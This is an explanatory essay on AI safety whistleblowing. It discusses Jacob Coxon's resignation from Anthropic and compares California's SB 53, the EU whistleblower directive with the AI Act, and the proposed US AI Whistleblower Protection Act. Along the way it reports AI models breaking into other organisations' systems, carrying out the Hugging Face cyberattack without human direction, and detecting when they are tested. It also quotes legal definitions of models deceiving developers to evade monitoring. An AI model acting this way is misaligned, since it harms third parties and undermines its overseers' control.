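Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, stressing that he spoke for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton,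 called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two days after Coxon's post, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly asked AI companies to be more open about the risks.

Mint reported that neither company answered him directly. Huamani (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon complained that a company in a race can't keep to that. The same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would consider slowing down, perhaps together with other developers.

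Within days of the resignation, Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow, as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. Coxon probably hastened a change that had already begun. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work over the summer, after their models broke into other organisations' systems, and *Pacing the Frontier* had come out in July.

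Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. President Trump, however, has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax".

On 5 October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. The Council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he thought a kill switch might help in the short term but that long-term safety required slower development of the most advanced models.

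### Mrinank Sharma's quieter exit

Seven months earlier, on 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and was more senior than Coxon, had resigned with a similar message. He wrote that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* describes his post as reflective and poetic, with references to Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. Some readers mocked it. PC Gamer quoted one who told Sharma he would be forgotten in a week, and another who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre".

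Sharma's post got about 1 million views in two days, and Coxon's got 115 million in about one day. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post, in which he criticised OpenAI's safety culture, had drawn 6.1 million. Coxon's message was blunter than Sharma's, and his colleagues vouched for it, but Lichtenberg mostly attributes the difference to timing. By September, large majorities of Americans opposed new data centres and many people were ready to hear something bad about AI companies.

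Lichtenberg also raises what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right, or of how much credit he deserves compared with Sharma. The two might differ in how much they gave up by resigning. Mills observes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years, so their stock had presumably vested.

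### Was it whistleblowing?

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, and *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed him among the "high-profile whistleblowers" due to testify. He meets some of the usual conditions, as he was an insider who went outside the chain of command and wanted to reduce the danger.

But he disclosed hardly any non-public information. The closest he came was saying that executives are more frightened in private than in public, and he didn't say which ones. He did call both companies irresponsible, which is an accusation of immoral conduct, but he didn't identify any skipped test or broken rule. Someone who defines whistleblowing broadly, as disclosing a danger, could still include him, though it is odd to call this disclosure when Anthropic's chief executive has described the same danger many times.

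"Public critic" seems a better description of Coxon than "whistleblower." People who hear that a whistleblower has left Anthropic will assume he caught the company doing something wrong, and Coxon said he had not. The word is unfair to Anthropic, and it sets Coxon up to disappoint anyone who asks what he revealed.

The distinction also matters legally. Most American whistleblower statutes don't protect Coxon because he reported nothing illegal. Some laws also protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" when nobody has broken the law. Human extinction is a substantial danger, but a forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030 isn't specific in the way a warning about one model's missing safety test would be. He also hasn't claimed that Anthropic punished him or forced him to leave, so he has no retaliation to contest.

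Menin has sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company pays for a violation they reported. She said that whistleblowers deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard". The Council heard from Coxon, but he would have received no money under her bill.

This gap in the law is probably sensible. If any gloomy prediction about AI gave an employee legal protection, employees who expected to lose their jobs could post one just to get that protection. People who resign as Coxon did will have to rely on recognition for acting on principle, and on private donors if they need money.

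### What giving up money shows

In his post, Coxon rejected some people's view that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". NDTV similarly argued that a warning gets a little harder to dismiss each time someone gives up real money to deliver it.

Economists call this costly signalling, an idea they usually trace to Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973). A signal is convincing if an insincere person would lose more than he gained by sending it. Suppose that quitting costs $250,000, and that the attention it brings is worth $100,000 in speaking fees and job offers. Someone who doesn't believe the warning would lose $150,000 by quitting, so he stays. A sincere person might also value a clear conscience and the freedom to speak at $300,000, in which case she would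 gain $150,000 by quitting.

If the attention were worth $1 million, the insincere person would quit too, so quitting wouldn't be evidence of sincerity. Coxon did become famous, but when he resigned, the obvious precedent at Anthropic was Sharma, who got a small fraction of the audience and a lot of jokes about poetry, so Coxon couldn't have counted on doing much better.

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much Coxon's resignation should raise our confidence that he means what he says. In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers who say that AI could kill everyone, 100 mean it and 100 are exaggerating. Ten of the sincere ones would quit just before their shares vested, but only one of the exaggerators would. Learning that a researcher in this group had quit then would raise the chance that he is sincere from 50% to 10 in 11, or about 91%.

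Coxon was therefore very probably sincere, but could still have been wrong. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. Suppose also that 3 in every 1,000 researchers will become worried enough to quit publicly this year if it is, and 2 in every 1,000 will if it isn't, because frightening ideas spread easily among colleagues. With 5,000 researchers in the industry, we should expect 15 public resignations if the danger is real and 10 if it is not.

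| Public resignations this year | Chance of catastrophe, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| At least one | 10% |
| Exactly 10 | 4% |
| Exactly 15 | 25% |

One sincere resignation does not change the estimate, because we were almost certain to hear about one either way. Only the total number of such resignations is informative, and even that misleads if people copy each other. Two more researchers spoke out the week Coxon resigned, and they may have been waiting for someone else to go first.

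To judge whether a claim is accurate, we have to look at the reasons for it and who is giving them. Coxon knew from his own work how fast models were improving. He told Mills that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which other researchers can check. But he did not specialise in controlling models, as Hubinger does. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is therefore better evidence about the danger than Coxon's lost shares, even though Hubinger kept his job.

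Equally sincere experts also disagree widely. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. That is half of Hubinger's minimum, even though the survey estimate was not limited to a ten-year period.

### "Blood money"

At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether his OpenAI shares undermined his credibility. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and that giving them up would strengthen his moral position, but said he was keeping them because he liked money. He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything.

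People ridiculed him on social media, and a few days later he changed his mind. He told AFP on 19 November that he had committed to giving everything he makes from the shares to AI safety organisations, though he hadn't said which ones (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He has never disclosed what the shares are worth, but they could be worth a lot of money if OpenAI goes public in 2027.

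I doubt that his OpenAI shares count against the sincerity of his warning. He is arguing against his own financial interest when he asks governments to slow OpenAI down, though only slightly, because one critic hardly affects a trillion-dollar valuation. Keeping the shares did show a limit to what he would give up. His pledge is weaker evidence of sincerity than his resignation, because he made it under public pressure and can't carry it out until he sells. But it is a better way of doing good than handing the shares back, which would only have made OpenAI's other owners richer.

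### Credit for people who helped build it

A harsher criticism is that Coxon deserves no credit at all. He spent three years making models more capable, and companies paid him very well for it. If the technology is as dangerous as he says, he helped create the danger, and by leaving he only stopped adding to it, which people don't usually get praised for.

Coxon also can't claim that he didn't know about the risks. He began his pretraining work around May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, left Google so that he could talk freely about them. If anything, the criticism applies more strongly to Coxon than to Sharma, whose job at Anthropic was to make its models safer.

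Still, people can deserve credit for meeting an obligation. Someone who meets one that most others ignore has done better than they have, especially if it meant giving up a lot. Coxon's colleagues had helped build the same systems, and many shared his fears. Most stayed, and most became multimillionaires when Anthropic went public, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

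Besides resigning, Coxon gave interviews, testified, and spoke to protesters outside his old office on the day the company made his former colleagues rich. He could have left quietly in November with his first shares and found another well-paid job. Nobody can say whether his actions made up for his work there, because nobody can measure how much danger one pretraining researcher added.

Generosity is also practical, because the people who build a dangerous thing usually know the most about it and are less likely to talk if everyone will treat them as culprits. Competition authorities apply this reasoning to cartels. In the United States, the first company to confess to fixing prices can escape criminal prosecution, even though it broke the law and profited from doing so. The authorities offer this to get the company's evidence and to make the other members worry about who will confess next,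 not because they admire the company.

The criticism is stronger when applied to giving Coxon money. A donor who compensated him for his lost Anthropic shares would be adding to savings he earned by doing the work he now condemns. Since he has promised his OpenAI money to AI safety organisations, the donor might as well give to them directly.

### Leaving or staying

Coxon said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying at Anthropic to do safety research, and that going back was "not completely out of the question". Ten days later he told AFP that there wasn't enough time for safety research to solve the problem and that only political action would slow the companies. He planned to work for a non-profit.

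People who stay can make a good case for equal credit. A company can replace a pretraining researcher within months, and Coxon acknowledged in his thread that his exit alone would not slow the race (Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). An employee who stays can see what is happening, object before a decision is final, and do safety research with models that outsiders can't use. She may also take a bigger risk. Coxon lost only what he chose to give up, while someone who keeps annoying her managers doesn't know whether or when they will fire her.

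Weeks before his employer's stock market listing, Hubinger told the public that the company had no plan for its most dangerous product. It would be strange to give him less credit than Coxon just because he kept working there.

Employees also gain financially by staying, so outsiders can't easily tell someone who stays to argue from someone who stays for the shares and only claims to argue. "Someone worse would take my place" is suspiciously like the reasoning Coxon criticised at Anthropic, where staff felt they had to build the technology because nobody else would do it responsibly. The excuse is more believable from a safety researcher than from someone whose work makes models more powerful. Either should be able to point to something they opposed, and ideally to something they would resign over.

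The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. This fits Coxon's claim at Stanford that AI companies give only "lip service" to slowing down, and do so to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If he is right about their motive, employees who argue from inside owe some of their influence to those who have left. But if all the worried employees leave, the company no longer has anyone it needs to appease.

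If Coxon goes back to an AI company to work on safety, people will probably call him a hypocrite. That charge seems wrong, as long as he takes the job for the reasons he gave at Stanford. He gave up the shares in September on the evidence he had then, and changing his mind about where he is most useful won't get them back.

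## Laws in force in California and the European Union

An employee who reports a danger and hopes to keep her job may well need protection from retaliation, though Coxon did not, because Anthropic did not punish him. California has protected some people in her position since 1 January 2026. In the European Union (EU), the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Either law can help her avoid a loss or recover it from her employer, but coverage depends on her job, her contract and where she works.

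### Who counts as a covered employee in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have extra duties.

The whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", which means one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

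1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

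Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. Korbak, the safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2026, presumably did too. Coxon probably did not, because his job was to make models more capable. It is harder to say whether an engineer qualifies if she maintains the computers and notices that a dangerous test is running without monitoring. Before speaking up, she would have to guess how a judge might read the job description her employer wrote.

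Other employees can still use an older statute, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 expressly preserves it, including for reports of SB 53 violations. A pretraining researcher therefore has some protection if she reports that her company broke the law, but none if she warns that a legal release could kill thousands of people.

### Which warnings California protects

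A covered employee can report that a catastrophic risk from her company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has broken the safety rules in SB 53. Her motive doesn't matter, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

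- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The single-incident rule also leaves out some large harms. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 100 people in separate cases, no single case would come near the threshold.

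The threshold depends on how bad one incident could be, not on the expected harm. Suppose one flaw is certain to kill 40 people, and another has a 1% chance of killing 1,000. The first has the higher expected death toll (40, against 10 for the second), but only a warning about the second can qualify, provided that a court accepts a 1% chance as "material", a term SB 53 does not define.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how high the threshold is. OpenAI's models carried out the cyberattack without human direction, but it is not known to have killed anyone or caused a billion dollars in property losses. An employee who had predicted exactly what happened would therefore not have been warning of a catastrophe as the law defines it. SB 53 would have protected her if she had argued, and reasonably believed, that the same weak testing might lead to something much worse. Sayidali and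 colleagues think the usual federal wording, "substantial and specific danger" without the word "catastrophic", suits such uncertain risks better.

Many employees will find it easier to report a breach of the safety rules. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. An employee who sees her company skip a test that it promised in its framework can report this without estimating how many people might die.

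How much this helps depends on what the company has promised. A company can easily break a promise to run a named test before every release, but a promise of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still faces in carrying out the law. That choice will affect how much an insider can safely report.

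Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects a report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect a report to a newspaper, a foreign regulator or an outside group such as METR. The three researchers fired by OpenAI said they had worked with board members, executives and outsiders. If they raised a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would cover what they told the board but not what they told METR.

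SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. Under this rule, OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a safety evaluator from going to the attorney general. But SB 53 does not restrict agreements not to criticise the company in public, which is what Kokotajlo refused to promise.

### The anonymous channel and the courts

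California's SB 53 says large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to show it to that person. Without these requirements, an internal complaint can easily get stuck below the board, and the person who made it may never hear what happened.

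However, the law does not set a deadline for finishing an investigation or require someone independent to run it. A company could send monthly updates for a year saying only that it is still investigating. The employee may go to the attorney general at any point, without waiting for the company to finish.

If the company retaliates, she can sue. This is the only part of the law that private individuals can enforce, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The contributing-factor test applies, which favours her more than a but-for test would.

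If a whistleblower wins her lawsuit, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. The court can also grant a temporary order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If her visa depends on her job, an order that quickly put her back on the payroll could help her more than a victory several years later.

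SB 53 is vaguer about compensation and doesn't specify how much lost pay or equity a whistleblower can recover, though she can still use the remedies in other state laws. The act sets no fine for retaliation. Its civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation is for companies that break the publishing and reporting rules, make false statements or ignore their own frameworks. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, which may matter to employees who work on military projects.

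### The dispute over the late amendments

Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. An analysis from the California Legislature confirms that the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. KALW's *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (2026) reports that internet freedom advocates now consider the law too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively.

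That judgment seems too harsh. Before 2026, a safety evaluator in California who warned of a legal but catastrophic release had no obvious protection, and now she has quite a lot. Luskin (2025) also criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with giving employees a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell workers about their rights.

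The text is probably narrow partly for political reasons. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to advise on a new approach. KALW reported that AI companies lobbied against SB 53 as well. Supporters of a broader version had good reason to worry that Newsom would veto it too.

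The legislature also explained that it wanted targeted rules that balance the benefits of AI against its risks, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that more legislation might be necessary later. A defender could also argue that people whose job is to assess risks have the best evidence, and that the attorney general's staff would struggle to sort their reports from hundreds of vaguer ones.

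These are decent arguments for leaving out small companies and weak reports, but poor ones for leaving out contractors, since a ban on retaliation places almost no burden on a company that doesn't retaliate. Excluding contractors is also hard to square with the rest of SB 53. Large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so the legislature wanted outsiders to look for dangers but gave them no protection if they found one.

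### Three ways to report in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) is a general whistleblower law. It sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, though states may give stronger protection. It covers breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, the environment, public health and data protection, including conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and she may report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to happen.

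The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers people who have left, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Colleagues who help the whistleblower, or who might suffer because of their connection with her, get the same protection from retaliation. This partly helps colleagues who confirm her story, who are often overlooked.

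She has three ways to report:

- **Internally.** Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within another three months. Each member state decides whether companies have to accept anonymous reports.
- **Externally.** She may go straight to the responsible public authority without telling her employer first. The authority has three months to respond, or six if it can justify the delay.
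- **Publicly.** She may go public if she has already reported to the authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also do so immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

The ordinary waiting periods are long for the AI industry. An employee who gives her company three months and then the authority six will wait more than nine months before she can talk to a journalist. By then the company may have released the model and its successor. The exception for urgent dangers is therefore important, but an employee who uses it risks a court later disagreeing about how urgent the danger was.

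### The reversed burden of proof

In EU proceedings, a worker need only prove that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds".

The engineer who forwarded a document to her personal email shows what difference this makes. She won under the contributing-factor test because her manager had written a message linking her treatment to her complaint to the board. Without that message, she would have little evidence in California except suspicious timing, and might fail to show that her report played any part. In the EU she would not need the message, because the company would have to justify firing her. It might succeed, since she did break the rule and it had fired other people for the same thing.

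The EU's whistleblower directive lists industry-wide blacklisting and damage to someone's reputation on social media among the forms of retaliation, two harms that are especially hard to prove. It also protects whistleblowers from lawsuits over secrecy, defamation or trade secrets if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. They cannot sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement. Member states must ensure that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation receive full compensation.

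The people a whistleblower accuses keep the presumption of innocence, and the authorities must protect their identity during the investigation. Member states must also penalise anyone who knowingly reports false information. This seems a sensible answer to the worry about false alarms, because it punishes liars without frightening people who make honest mistakes.

### What governments in the EU must provide

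Unlike SB 53, Article 20 of the directive requires governments to help whistleblowers. How much they must do depends on the kind of help.

| Help | Must the member state provide it? |
|---|---|
| Free, independent advice about procedures, rights and remedies | Yes |
| Assistance from the authorities in dealing with bodies that protect against retaliation | Yes |
| Legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases | Yes, under existing EU rules on legal aid |
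| Legal aid in other cases, and legal counselling | Only as national law provides |
| Financial assistance | Optional |
| Psychological support | Optional |

Free advice is the most useful support for someone who hasn't yet decided whether to speak. A lawyer can tell her which authority to approach and what to leave out, before she makes a mistake and loses her protection. Where national law allows it, the authorities can also certify that she qualifies for protection, which could help her in court.

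Whistleblowers often need the optional items most. Even in a state that offers money or therapy, somebody who becomes ill or runs out of savings without going to court may get nothing, because the directive describes this support as "in the framework of legal proceedings". Some states have gone further. Since 2022, French judges have been able to order an employer to advance a whistleblower's legal costs, and to contribute to her living costs if her finances have seriously worsened.

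Article 20 fits the fairness argument quite well. The public benefits from reports, so taxpayers cover part of the cost of making them, and an employer that retaliates pays for the damage it does. But when the employer has done nothing wrong, such as when someone resigns on principle, the directive doesn't require anyone to replace the lost income.

### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

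Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to people who report infringements of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). The European Commission announced that this protection would start on 2 August 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began to enforce the act on the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

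AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that many reports already qualified for protection before August, because the AI Act is a product safety law and the directive already covered product safety. The argument is plausible, but an employee who relied on it would have risked her job. Even now, some member states may be slow to apply the new protection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

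In November 2025, the AI Office opened its own reporting channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models, or to certain other AI systems that the office supervises. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but must give their names.

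The whistleblower submits a report in any official EU language, with documents if she has them, and doesn't need to identify herself. She then gets access to a secure inbox, where she can follow the case and answer questions while staying anonymous. AIWI reports that three members of staff receive all the reports and need her consent to pass on anything that identifies her. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to report on its findings within three months, or six at most. (AIWI advised the office on the tool's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, but it admits that it can't verify how they work in practice.)

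The AI Office welcomes reports about any activity that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. The law protects a narrower range of reports, so a person could lose her job for sending one that the office welcomes. Someone in San Francisco can use the tool, but AIWI warns that the EU's protection from retaliation applies only to people whose contracts come under EU law. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include European regulators. A Californian who reports to the AI Office must therefore rely mostly on staying anonymous, unless she also has a case under American securities law.

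### One evaluator under both laws

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model for a large frontier developer. She finds that it can guide an amateur through making a poison gas, and estimates that an attack could kill about 20 people. The company plans to release the model in three weeks. She tells her manager that the company should not release it, and the company dismisses her.

**An employee in San Francisco** is a covered employee because assessing this sort of risk is her job. Her manager is a permitted recipient, and help with a chemical weapon is one of the listed dangers. But 20 deaths are too few for the risk to count as catastrophic, so SB 53 does not protect her warning. It would protect her if she had also reported that the company was breaking a promise in its framework, for example by skipping a review, or if she had reasonable evidence that an attack might kill 60 people. This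 gives her an incentive to mention the worst case, and a careful evaluator who reports only her best estimate may go unprotected.

SB 53 does not protect a contractor in San Francisco, even if the gas could kill 10,000 people and the company has ignored its entire framework. To be protected, she would first have to persuade a court that she was really an employee the company had misclassified.

For an employee in Dublin, the directive sets no minimum number of deaths, but her report must concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Once a model is on the market, the directive protects her if she reasonably believes her company has failed to do this. Her protection is less certain before release, because the AI Act, in the text on ETO AGORA, does not apply to research, testing or development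 before a model reaches the market. She could argue that the company was about to release the model without fixing it, and that the directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur. That argument ought to succeed three weeks before a planned launch, but would be much weaker a year before one.

**A contractor in Dublin** is in the same position as the employee. Ending her contract early because of her report counts as retaliation, and the company has to prove that it had another good reason.

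The table shows whether each of them has protection for a report to her manager.

| What she reports | California employee | California contractor | EU employee or contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger to 20 people that breaks no law | No | No | Probably not |
| A danger to 60 people that breaks no law | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A failure to follow the company's framework | Yes | No | Only if it also breaches EU law |
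| A failure to reduce systemic risk under the AI Act | Only if it also meets a California test | No | Yes |

Surprisingly, California does better than the EU in the second row. The difference may not come up often in practice, because a company that releases a model it knows could kill 60 people has probably broken the AI Act too, if the act applies to it.

### Use of the laws up to December 2026

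No retaliation case under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026. A former xAI engineer has sued in California over his dismissal, but it isn't clear that he relies on SB 53. It is also unclear how many people have used the AI Office's tool. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of whether the laws work, because reports are confidential and employees have nothing to sue over if their company quietly listens to them. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on covered employees' reports.

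On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) describes claims about public nuisance and unfair business practices, and mentions none under SB 53. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, and asked anyone with relevant information to contact it. SB 53 would protect an OpenAI safety evaluator who responded if she knew of a catastrophic risk. Other employees could use the older law on reporting illegal conduct, but neither law would protect a contractor.

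AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws help whistleblowers mainly by creating new duties, because an insider who sees a company neglect them can report something illegal. New York's AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, has already invited AI workers to use a confidential portal. New York's general whistleblower law may matter more, because it protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger and covers independent contractors. The evaluator would probably be safer in New York than in San Francisco, whatever her contract.

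### What an insider still stands to lose

Legal protection reduces the expected loss from speaking up, but rarely to zero. Suppose retaliation would cost the evaluator $500,000 and a lawsuit another $100,000, and she would recover all of it if she won. With a 60% chance of winning, she would lose $240,000 on average (40% of $600,000). If the EU's reversed burden of proof raised her chance to 80%, her average loss would be $120,000. These chances are invented, but any chance below 100% would leave her worse off on average than if she had kept quiet.

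SB 53 does not provide for whistleblower rewards, and AIWI notes that the AI Office does not offer any. Omitting rewards is reasonable if the aim is only to compensate people, but it does little to encourage those who care mostly about their own finances, who may know as much as anyone else.

Both laws also assume that an employer has retaliated against the worker. OpenAI threatened to take Kokotajlo's vested equity because he would not promise to stay silent, and he had reported nothing. He would have had a fairly good complaint under the EU directive if OpenAI had taken the equity because he reported a breach. As it was, he would have needed a lawyer willing to argue his case under ordinary contract law.

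## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill is S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House, and it was still pending in November 2026. It would probably protect a contractor in San Francisco who warns that a lawful AI release could kill 20 people. California's AI law does not protect her, and no federal law clearly does.

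### Who and what the bill would cover

The U.S. Senate text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Any business that pays them for work counts as an employer, however small. Workers qualify whatever their duties, so the Act would have covered Coxon at Anthropic, and it would cover a nurse whose hospital uses AI to decide which patients to treat first.

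The bill protects reports about two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let somebody acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. The memo that Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI board members about foreign spies fits this definition well, although existing law probably didn't cover it. A model breaking out of a test and attacking another company doesn't fit, because nobody acquires the model.

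The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second part matters more for AI safety, because few of the AI releases that people worry about would break a federal law.

The bill would protect a worker who reasonably believes what she reports, even if she is wrong. Luskin describes the requirement as good faith, but reasonable belief is usually a bit stricter, because courts also ask whether someone with the same training and information could have believed it.

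The bill protects an employee who reports to her supervisor, a colleague with the power to investigate, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. It doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist or an outside group such as METR. It also protects only "lawful" acts, which could cause trouble for someone who hands over technical documents. Since 2016, federal law has let people give trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. The bill has no similar rule for a danger that breaks no law, so a careful employee would describe the danger and leave out the model's design.

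### What makes a danger substantial and specific

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers only federal government employees. Courts have had decades to interpret the phrase.

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, then chief of the US Park Police. In 2003 she told The Washington Post that accidents had increased on a busy parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The government fired her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. It eventually held that the law protected her remark about the accidents, without requiring proof that the understaffing would cause a catastrophe. She got her job back in 2011.

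A warning that a model due for release in three weeks can guide an amateur through making poison gas should satisfy this test, even if the likely death toll is 20, well below SB 53's threshold. A general forecast of human extinction, like Coxon's, would probably still fail because it is too distant and speculative.

However, the bill also requires that the employer failed to respond appropriately, a requirement Chambers never faced. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, strongly recommend deleting it. (They wrote this analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, or CARMA, a think tank. Both want Congress to pass the bill.) They know of no other federal whistleblower law with such a condition, and the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A worker would have to argue about both the danger and the company's handling of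 it, and the company could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

The condition also causes a problem for the first person to notice a danger. Suppose an engineer discovers that a test has no monitoring, tells her manager, and is fired the next day. The company hasn't failed to respond yet, because it has only just found out, so her lawyer would have to argue that firing her was itself the failure. A judge might accept this, but a law meant to encourage early internal reports shouldn't leave it in doubt.

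### From the Labor Department to a federal court

Under the bill, an engineer fired for reporting a danger would have to complain to the Department of Labor before she could sue. The department would handle her case under rules that Congress wrote for airline whistleblowers. These include the contributing-factor test, which would be easier for her to meet than a but-for test.

If the Department of Labor hasn't reached a final decision after 180 days, and the delay isn't due to the whistleblower's bad faith, she may take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Cases that go through a hearing and an appeal often take much longer than 180 days, so most workers who want a jury could probably get one.

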